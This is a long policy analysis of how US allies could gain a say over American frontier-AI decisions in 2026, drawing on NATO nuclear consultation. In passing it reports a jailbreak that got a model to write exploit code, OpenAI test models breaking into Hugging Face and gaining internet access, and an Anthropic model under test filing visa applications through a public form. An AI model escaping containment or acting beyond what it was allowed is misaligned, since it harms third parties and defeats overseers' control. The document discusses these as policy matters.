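Britain lost the Quebec promise partly because of its legal form. A president made it in secret and Congress never approved it, so his successors could bargain it away in the minutes of a meeting, and Congress had no reason to protect it. The sharing that began in 1958 rested on an amended statute and a published agreement, and it has continued under every president since. An AI treaty approved by the Senate would be more secure than the Quebec Agreement, but a later act of Congress could still override it within the United States.

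Britain's remaining consent rights, however, came from custody and geography rather than law. The United States needed British crews to start the Thor missiles, and it needs British territory for its bases. Britain's one veto over what the United States did with weapons elsewhere depended only on a signed agreement, and it was gone within five years. The Multilateral Force would have given allies some custody, but only of the ships in the fleet. Judged by custody and geography, an allied veto over a model running in an allied data centre, with allied staff and allied keys, has a fair chance of lasting. A veto over what American companies train in Texas has a fair chance only if the kill switches work and American governments keep allowing them.

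Britain's usefulness to Washington mostly explains when it gained and lost nuclear privileges. It got its veto while its scientists were helping to build the bomb, lost it after the war, and got cooperation back within a year of Sputnik, when it had missile sites and a hydrogen bomb of its own to offer. But it never regained the general veto, even in 1958, when the Americans badly needed its missile sites. This is one ally's experience with one technology, so the timing and bargains may differ with AI. The British negotiators of 1947 also gave up the uranium in a single agreement. A founder of an AI project could avoid that mistake by supplying its chips or money in yearly instalments for as long as its key still worked.

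## Would Washington grant a say, and what can allies bargain with?

In 2026 Washington decided several times who could use the best American AI models, and its allies had almost no part in those decisions. But they supply things the American AI industry would struggle to replace, and some writers think allies could trade these for guaranteed access or even a share in the decisions.

### The June cut-off

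On 2 June Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, to about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. The first 50 or so members had already used Anthropic's cyber model, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) names none of the newcomers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the newspaper's source also listed members in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

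It is not clear that ENISA got to use the model before the cut-off. New members first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported only that the agency was about to get access, and a month later a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to talks about it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Europe received Mythos 5 on 2 June, but that model was not released until 9 June.

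Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, whereas Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched the two models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that its other models would keep running, so any ally that already had Mythos Preview presumably kept it.

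The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could write the code, though it was judging its own product. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

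Washington lifted the order on Tuesday 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, though accounts of when it ended differ by a day. Anthropic turned Fable back on for users worldwide on 1 July. Some American organisations had a head start with Mythos 5 because the government had approved them on 26 June. When the order ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over when its foreign Glasswing partners could have the model.

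### Did anyone ask the allies?

Washington would almost certainly not grant allies a say. The best evidence is the testimony that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. He said the order had not gone through a review by other government departments and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to sign off on these letters, so Commerce could cut off every ally without the State Department's agreement.

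The allies also reacted as if they had not been told in advance. The European Commission said it had "taken note of Anthropic's statement" and was assessing what the order meant for users in the EU (*US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*). By 22 June, Britain and the EU were lobbying for exemptions (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the other six G7 countries were "quite annoyed and upset" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Making China the elephant in the room*). Washington may have privately warned London or Ottawa, but nobody has reported it.

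Britain could have helped, because its AI Security Institute was one of the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before launch. Washington was worried about those safeguards, but there is no sign that it asked the institute for its results.

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said publicly that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but added that Canada would be at fault if it did not learn the lesson and diversify. The French MEP Christophe Grudler said the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model, though any pilot could have run for only three days.

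### From Ankara to December

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the order ended. The Next Web reported that an official had told Politico before the summit that AI and cyber would get only brief mentions in the closing statement. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of cyber policy at NATO, expected informal talks instead, because allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. The State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone. Jeanne Shaheen, an American senator, planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models.

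The NPG always had nuclear weapons on its agenda, so its ministers could discuss them regularly even when they disagreed. NATO had no such committee for AI, so an ally that wanted to discuss the June order had to raise it informally with American officials.

That month the White House also took over decisions that the companies had been making. Two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases, but the White House had already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). An ally that had spent the spring trying to win over Anthropic now had to persuade the White House as well.

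A presidential order of 2 June asked for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear in mid-October whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

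Britain ran into this uncertainty in late September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models before release. It wanted an American review first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies did not object. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new model, Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for British testing, Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By 11 October the White House had withdrawn its request. The reason is not public, so the withdrawal might show that Britain has influence or only that the request was a bad idea.

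American government testers have a firmer promise. When the June order ended, Anthropic committed to giving designated American government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so they could test both before broad release. It also promised staff and computing capacity for the work. These commitments give allied governments no role, though the company hoped they might be the start of a template for global coordination.

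The trusted-partners scheme from the G7 summit seems to have made no progress. There is no public sign that Washington ever chose a partner country or published criteria for one, and the American programme with the same name is for companies. Allies instead got more cooperation against China. In mid-November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technology and supply chains exposed to China-related risks, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. The agreement, as reported, does not cover access to American models.

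### What allies have to offer

Forethought published a plan for middle powers in May 2026, a month before the order. The plan starts from the fact that the United States needs allies to stay ahead of China. Forethought argues that allies should help in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. It does not recommend that middle powers build their own frontier models.

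The plan gives priority to access because access alone might keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates economic value only when combined with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, most of the gains could go to those who provide these things. The plan presents this as a hope, which would fail if one company pulled far ahead, or if AI and robots replaced the factories and skilled people.

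The allies' strongest assets are lithography, materials and memory. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan supplies materials and wafers, and South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. American technology companies depend on all of these, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and five of those companies expect to spend over $700 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure.

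But withholding these assets would take months or years to do much damage. The Commerce Department can cut off an ally's access to a model in an evening, whereas chip factories that stopped receiving Dutch machines would keep using the ones they have. Much of the damage would fall on Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, and on the allies' own exporters. Washington also has legal control over some of these exports, because its rules cover certain chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology.

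**Testing expertise.** Britain's institute is probably the best government tester of AI outside the United States, and American companies have benefited from its work. But this gives Britain limited leverage, because British testing can inform Washington's decisions but isn't required for them. In the September episode, one request from the White House was enough for the companies to hold back, and the United States has its own testing centre at the Commerce Department.

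**Sites for data centres.** Forethought suggests that allies host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. American AI companies might like this because it would give them more leverage with their own government. The data centres would still depend on American chips and software, though. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, which remains exposed to American jurisdiction because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

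The United Arab Emirates has done better than most American allies at getting a regular hearing. Under an agreement signed in May 2025, officials from the State, Commerce, Energy, War and Treasury departments meet Emirati officials and companies in a standing working group on AI, according to UAE Preferred. The country is not a treaty ally, which suggests that a partner with something to offer can get a committee. Even so, the working group had evidently not given the Emirates a part in deciding on controls. After the June order, the Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" rather than have controls imposed on them.

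**Customers and investors.** Losing foreign customers hurts American companies quickly. During the cut-off, the heads of firms such as Nvidia and Adobe were in talks with the administration to try to get the models back. The order also undermined Washington's own plans. According to MeriTalk, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for exporting American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". A Brookings commentary accuses the administration of destroying that strategy. France said it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, citing the cut-off as a reason.

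Forethought wants allies to use American AI more, so that cutting them off would cost the companies more, but the allies would lose more too. It also suggests that allies buy large stakes in AI companies in return for guarantees of access, but a Commerce Department letter can override those guarantees.

### The threat to turn to China

Forethought thinks allies' bargaining power depends on having a credible alternative, and that China is the only one. It argues that if Washington refused access and Beijing offered it, allies should be willing to sell their chips and chip-making machines to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would currently discuss.

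Emmanuel Macron has tried a much milder version. He had a call with Xi Jinping before the G7 summit, and Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Osmonbekov that Macron was trying to "play China off of the U.S." to create some leverage. The attempt didn't visibly change what Washington offered at the summit.

Allies could more believably threaten to use Chinese models than to supply China with Dutch machines. Some of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a government can download and run them without a deal with Beijing. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. An ally could therefore replace a lost American model for ordinary office work and programming, but it would have no good substitute for the cyberdefence tool it most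 wanted in June.

Selling the machines to China, or even threatening to, would also give Washington a reason to share less, because American officials hold back models partly out of fear that China will get hold of them. Japan and South Korea would be putting their own security at great risk, since they rely on American protection against China and North Korea.

Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target is a Chinese-led AI organisation launched in July, but the draft doesn't name China, so the wording could also cover an independent project among allies. It is unclear whether the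 State Department sent the letter.

### The 1960s hand and today's

NATO's non-nuclear members had three main things to bargain with when Washington created the NPG. They hosted American weapons on their territory, and they supplied many of the troops who would have to fight first. Some could also have built their own nuclear weapons, which Washington badly wanted to prevent, above all in West Germany.

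| Asset in the 1960s | Closest AI counterpart | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Territory for missiles, bombers and warheads | Sites for data centres | Weak: a missile with a range of 1,500 miles had to be in Europe, but a model can run in Texas |
| Troops for the front line | Chip machines, materials and memory | Good: the United States needs them and could not replace them quickly |
| The possibility of their own bombs | Their own frontier models | Weak: a convincing attempt might cost $500 billion |
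| No close equivalent | Customers for American models | New, and it hurts companies more than officials |
| No close equivalent | Switching to Chinese models | Believable for ordinary work only |

The weak match in the third row matters most. A West German bomb would have frightened Moscow and other allies and damaged American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, so Washington was willing to give Bonn a say to prevent one. A European frontier model would annoy some American companies, but Trump has criticised Europe for not having a stronger AI industry. Washington therefore has little reason to offer allies a say in return for not building one.

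Allies' territory gave them the most influence when Washington needed it for the decision in question, as it did for the missiles of 1979. In June 2026 the United States needed no foreign help to send a letter to a company in California, but it does need Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep chip-making machines from China. Allies would therefore do better to agree to match American chip controls only if Washington promises to warn them before it restricts a model.

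### Quiet leverage or open threats

Brookings would probably dislike that bargain. It recommends that middle powers preserve enough capacity and choice to avoid subordination, but argues that their positions in the chip supply chain "should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because using them that way would invite a confrontation. Washington could attach conditions to exports of processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips, or use its military alliances to discourage countries from taking part. Brookings hopes instead that both sides will show restraint once it is clear how much they depend on each other.

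To get there, it proposes pooling large training runs, computing capacity and testing while each country keeps control of its own applications. Governments would also use public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year in the EU, to create a market for AI in hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where it matters who controls the system. Each member would get access in proportion to its contribution, and major decisions would need a supermajority.

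This is sensible preparation, but it relies too much on restraint. Mutual dependence was already obvious in June, when Dutch machines and Korean memory were going into American data centres as usual, and the Commerce Department cut off both countries anyway. The department probably wasn't thinking about them. A threat works only on officials who notice it before they act, so allies need a way to remind Washington of their interests when it is making the decision. A written agreement with modest, predictable consequences would do that with less risk of confrontation than threatening to halt the chip trade during a crisis.

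### Does the allies' position weaken with time?

Forethought thinks that the longer middle powers wait to ask for binding limits on American superintelligence, the further ahead the United States will be and the less it will need them. The argument is strongest for a period in which AI does most research and engineering. A country with such systems might learn to make its own chipmaking machines and memory, or become rich and powerful enough to ignore its suppliers. Forethought therefore wants allies to press constantly, starting with smaller requests, such as seeing the rules that govern the behaviour of the AI systems the American government uses.

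Before that point, the allies' position may well improve for a while, because each new American data centre needs more Korean memory and each new advanced chip factory needs more Dutch machines. The American effort to sign up suppliers through Pax Silica suggests that Washington does not expect to do without them soon. If the allies' leverage does peak, it will probably do so during the current building boom.

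Allies may also waste their leverage by bargaining separately. Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica early, and the EU followed in late June 2026, after France initially opposed it. The EU signed within days of the end of the cut-off, without obtaining a public promise about future access in return. It did send a delegation to arrange a regular dialogue with Washington on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, which may still produce something. One reader of the Forethought plan asked whether middle powers would remain a bloc or drift into individual relationships with the United States, and so far they have mostly dealt with Washington individually.

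### Why Washington would keep control

American officials have reasonable arguments for refusing allies a say. One is that a model good at finding security flaws will find them in software everyone uses, including the American government. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers because it wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A short head start for defenders in the country that built the model is easy to justify, but less so when it делays Britain, which shares much of its intelligence with the United States and would be repairing the same software. Washington dropped the request within about three weeks.

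The risk of theft is a stronger argument against some allied requests than others. It applies fully to Forethought's proposed data centres abroad, but an ally that only wants a warning before a cut-off needs no technical secrets. The June order concerned a way for ordinary users to get around the safeguards, not stolen weights.

The need for speed also gives Washington a reason to act alone. If a dangerous model were in public use, an hour's delay to telephone allies could do harm. But the June order also bypassed the State Department, and the government took 14 days to let the first American organisations back in and 18 to lift the order. It had time to consult allies about restoring access, even if it had none before the shutdown.

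The complaint about free-riding is more political. American investors put about $286 billion into AI companies in 2025, according to figures cited by Brookings, and European governments now want the result while regulating the companies that produced it. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially". European officials have said their own laws are "not up for negotiation", and an American official could fairly ask why American decisions should be. Allies can answer that they pay for the models they use and make much of the equipment those models depend on.

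The present administration also dislikes sharing authority. Its delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 rejected global governance of AI and offered other countries American technology to build their own "sovereign" AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That policy treats allies as customers. Trump has also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant. He might not object to a body of close allies with no veto on those grounds, since Washington would still make the decisions.

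### What would show that Washington had changed its mind

More access would be weak evidence that Washington is willing to give allies a say, because it can grant and withdraw access without sharing any decision. The end of the June order and the October reversal on British testing both restored what allies had before. Summit declarations and new supply-chain pacts also require Washington to give up very little.

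Publishing the secret framework would be a better sign, especially if it set out when companies may share models with allied governments. Kessler has described the June restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). If Washington drafts such standards, it could ask allied governments for comments before finishing them, as it asks American companies. It would be a bad sign if allied governments learned the contents from a press release.

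A change in procedure at the Commerce Department would be more convincing still. Commerce could require the State Department's agreement before sending a letter that cuts off allied users, or commit in writing to notifying named governments at the same time as the company. Either step would be convincing because it would slow American officials down a little. Congress could write either step into law, so that the next president could not drop it as quietly as Truman's officials deleted his promise to Attlee.

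The next emergency will test whether Washington gives allies a say. If Washington restricts another model, it will matter whether allied ministers hear about it from an American official or from the company's website, and whether their hospitals and cyberdefence agencies regain access on the same day as American ones. The strongest evidence would be a decision that Washington delayed or changed because an ally had objected beforehand. The NPG took about twelve years to produce a clear example of that.

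## Which AI decisions could an allied body be consulted on, and when?

The 1969 guidelines prepared NATO for the use of nuclear weapons in a European war, which has never happened. Guidelines on AI would be used much more often. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after Mythos 5, so both releases could have fallen between two meetings of an allied group that met twice a year. The group would have to agree on general rules in advance and leave individual models to officials who could meet at short notice. It would also have to deal with the companies, because they make most of the decisions.

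### Seven decisions

| Decision | Who decides today | Who hears beforehand | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The company | The European Commission, for models meant for the EU market | Up to two weeks after the company knows the model's size |
| Using the model inside the company | The company | Usually nobody outside | None |
| Safety testing | The company, under voluntary agreements | American testers, usually British ones | Varies by model |
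| Limited release to chosen users | The company, with the White House | US agencies | Up to 30 days |
| General release | The company, sometimes under pressure from the White House | US agencies | Up to 30 days |
| Military use | The American military, within its contracts | No general rule | None promised |
| A pause in training | The company | Nobody has to | None |

The table leaves out sudden withdrawals like the one in June, which the Commerce Department can order alone and which gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

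### Training and internal use

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the US government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to share the results of safety tests. But according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, companies never had to run a particular test or report that a model had gained a particular ability. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Commission now has a clearer legal right to information about large training runs than any American agency. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model for the European market will pass 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

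A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Thieves could steal the weights, staff could misuse the model, or it could escape human control before training has finished. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face in July. An allied group consulted only on releases would have heard about those models too late.

Outsiders see very little of this stage. Britain's AI Security Institute has a partial view from attacking the monitoring systems that companies use to watch their own models, and it published early lessons in July. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is more detailed. It calls for certified outside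 assessors to examine both powerful models in internal use and progress towards AI that improves itself, and to report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. It also calls for democracies to agree on how to measure that progress and to tell one another about it. An allied group could do that work.

Allies could ask for reports at set points. *Safety Features* recommends three triggers for a government-run project: a regular interval, such as every quarter; a set increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips; and the appearance of any ability on an agreed list. Reporting thresholds should be well below danger thresholds, so that there is time to act.

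The companies already use the compute trigger for their own tests, but with different multiples. As of 2025, OpenAI tested again after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold one. If effective compute grew 16-fold, OpenAI would test four times, Anthropic twice and Google once. Allies that wanted comparable reports would need one multiple for all the companies. Choosing it is a technical job that officials could finish before any particular model existed.

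The reports would contain trade secrets, such as the size of a training run and how well it was going, but would not need to include the model's weights or the training method.

### Testing before release

Joint testing is the best channel any ally has now. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a 2024 agreement between the British and American AI institutes to test advanced models together, share access to them and exchange experts. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI has since made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, which show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

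The partnership still works, at least on Chinese models. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were due for release. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

British access to the American models themselves has been less steady. Anthropic left the institute out of testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. That was three weeks before the White House request to hold back models became public, so the company may have made the choice itself. At about the same time, the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The White House request came from the Office of the National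 Cyber Director, Kelly reports, and a senior official described it as the policy for every new frontier model. If so, Washington had either let the British test Astra anyway or examined it first.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had worked closely with the Americans on this and was "very confident" about testing the latest models. But he would not promise that the arrangement was permanent for a country "reliant on someone else's technology".

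Testing gives Britain much more information than it gives other allies. An international network of institutes met in Seoul in July to work on best practice for evaluation, but methods are useful only to members that have a model to test. Canadian or Japanese ministers need only the results and somebody they trust to explain them. The British institute could brief them, if the companies and the US government agreed, without more people handling the model.

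Some allies will still want their own testers, and the security risk depends on how much those testers can see. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has matched levels of access to the risks each creates, and recommends common access tiers. An allied group could agree in advance which tier each member's testers qualify for.

### Who gets the model first

The 30-day government review in the order of 2 June 2026 is the closest thing to a consultation period. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government reviews a model before companies release it to "other trusted partners", and the public gets it last. The choice of those partners affects allies directly, and it comes with a few weeks' notice.

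The arrangement is still hard for an ally to use. It is voluntary, and the order rules out a mandatory licence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a secret benchmark of hacking ability. The framework that followed in August covers only closed models, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The framework restricts access to models under review and requires detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible, so Washington will usually see a nearly finished product. Allies who hear about it from Washington cannot expect to change how the company trained it.

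It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) got no comment from the EU and no reply from Britain on this. By one account, Washington imposed the export ban of 12 June after Anthropic shared a powerful version of its Mythos-class model with a South Korean telecoms company without permission, though the Council on Foreign Relations describes the cause as hotly debated. With an agreed list of foreign partners, Anthropic would at least have known whether it needed permission.

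An allied group could agree on the criteria for that list, perhaps once a year, and comment on particular names during the 30 days. It would need the proposed list and a summary of the test results. Allied cyberdefence agencies would also need some of the most sensitive information, namely the flaws the model had already found in software they use.

OpenAI proposes a compulsory CAISI evaluation, with a deadline, before general release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the model, and the company could go ahead if the testers missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that such a rule would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. An allied group would get even less from it if the results arrived on launch day. Allies would benefit more from another part of OpenAI's plan, which would leave companies free to share models with other testers before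 or during the American review. With that freedom in place, the White House could not have asked companies to make the British wait, or at least not as easily.

### Military use

NATO already has general rules on military AI. In 2021 the allies endorsed six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness, reliability and "governability", which means roughly that people can notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off. The principles are the nearest AI equivalent of the 1969 guidelines. NATO's revised strategy mentions frontier models as a kind of AI with its own risks, and offers the alliance as a forum for exchanging information.

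NATO also has a Data and AI Review Board with one nominee from each member. It writes voluntary standards and toolkits for national governments, and its nominees can come from universities or companies as well as ministries. The board could supply experts to a planning group, but it was not designed to discuss whether the American military should use a particular model, and its nominees could not commit their governments.

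An allied group could usefully discuss narrower questions, such as whether the United States should warn an ally before a model attacks a target through that ally's networks. In 1968 NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the countries that nuclear use would most directly involve, and a similar rule could work for cyber operations. Ministers could agree to it without hearing about any actual operation, and the military would guard those details more closely than anything else on the list.

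### Incidents and pauses

When a model does something dangerous, allies will usually hear about it afterwards, so how soon they hear matters most. Since January 2026, California has given large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. Both deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident, and the reports go to state officials.

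The federal government added its own demand for incident reporting on 9 October, after a disclosure by Anthropic. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic model under test had filed 20 American visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them. It learned about them from Anthropic on 8 October, more than four months after the first. It is unclear when Anthropic itself found out. The White House task force then called disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement included no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

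If the form had belonged to the Canadian government, no American rule would have required the company to tell Ottawa. Allies could ask that companies send any report involving a foreign system to that country's government on the same day. They should watch the wording, because OpenAI's blueprint calls for reports on incidents "involving deployed models", which might not cover a model that escapes from a test, as in the Hugging Face case.

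Urgent warnings need a faster system. *Safety Features* suggests copying CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An allied version would need a duty officer in each capital and an agreed list of what counts as urgent. The first message could be short, with technical details to follow once the flaw was fixed.

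Allies could be consulted before a company resumes training after a pause, but an emergency shutdown cannot wait for them. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and started again on 1 October. No government had to approve either step. The 11 days between them were long enough to brief allied officials on the incident and hear their views before training resumed. By contrast, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an OpenAI system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and consulting allies before giving that order would take too long. OpenAI also now reviews each model before staff start using it and again before release. Those reviews must have dates, which the company could share with allied officials.

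### One model, week by week

The timetable below is illustrative. Its timings are invented, except for the 30-day review, and no company or government has agreed to any of the allied steps.

| Week | At the company | What the allied group could do | What it would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks before | Managers choose the size of the training run | Officials get a forecast of runs expected in the next six months | Rough computing power and dates |
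| 0 | Training starts | Nothing; the agreed general rules apply | Nothing |
| 12 | Staff start using an early version for research | Officials hear within two weeks if it has passed an agreed threshold | Test scores, and what the model may do unsupervised |
| 16 | Outside testing starts | British and American testers work in parallel | The model, for the testers only |
| 18 | The 30-day government review starts | Washington briefs officials by day 7 and takes written views until day 20 | Summary of the results, proposed early users |
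| 23 | Chosen partners get the model | Allied cyberdefence agencies start on the same day as American ones | Flaws found in shared software |
| 27 | General release | Ministers discuss at their next meeting whether the rules worked | Incident reports |
| Any time | An incident or a sudden restriction | Duty officers get a call when the company does | A short description |

Allies would get information at several points in this timetable, but Washington would consult them about the model only once, between days 7 and 20 of the review. They would have 13 days to form a view, and Washington would have ten days to consider it. They would never have a veto, but they would have more say over the general rules, which they would help write before week 0. NATO reached roughly this balance with its guidelines.

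### Who holds the information

In the 1960s the US government owned the warheads, knew what they could do and chose what to tell its allies. With AI it often has to ask a company first. The order of 2 June promises companies confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property when they hand over a model. The government would probably need the companies' permission, or new terms, to share what it learned with a dozen other governments. The companies would have reason to hesitate, because some allies have their own AI developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

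Access is also inconsistent. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the standards as fragmented, with the labs deciding case by case while governments try to regain some oversight. An allied group could have a good relationship with the Commerce Department and still hear nothing about a model the department had not seen.

But private ownership also lets allies deal directly with the companies. British testers work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and an AI group could invite companies to brief ministers, which would have made little sense in the Nuclear Planning Group. The companies would be arguing for their own interests, so allies would want a second source of information.

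Allies could ask for a summary of what outside safety auditors find at AI companies. In September six companies signed a voluntary, nonbinding accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that they have until the end of December to hire the auditors. A company could refuse to share the findings, but asking would take little effort, and allies could go to a single office, the White House task force. The task force began work in October on a 120-day clock, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and it could accommodate a request most easily before its procedures settle.

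### How much time there is

Supporters of consultation have a good argument that AI decisions leave time for it. A president facing incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to respond, whereas the invented model above takes more than six months from the start of training to general release. Companies also have to reserve chips and electricity well before a large training run. The same questions come up with every model, so an answer agreed for one will often work for the next.

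The sceptics' best evidence is how slowly alliances work. The NPG took nearly three years to produce its first guidelines. If Anthropic released a new version of Mythos every twelve weeks, it would release 13 in that time. The Korean group needed only a little over a year, but that is still long enough for five versions. Rules based on a computing-power limit would go out of date particularly fast, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. Allies could reduce this problem by basing rules on abilities instead, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help.

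AI-assisted research could shorten the timetable. OpenAI wrote in June that it saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development, and expected this to create problems that existing institutions are not equipped to handle. If the 23 weeks between the start of training and limited release fell by half, a fixed 30-day review would go from about a fifth of that period to more than a third. Companies would press Washington to shorten the review, and the allies' 13 days would be easy to cut. The review has already shrunk once, from the 90 days allowed in a draft of the 2 June order, according to Tom's Hardware.

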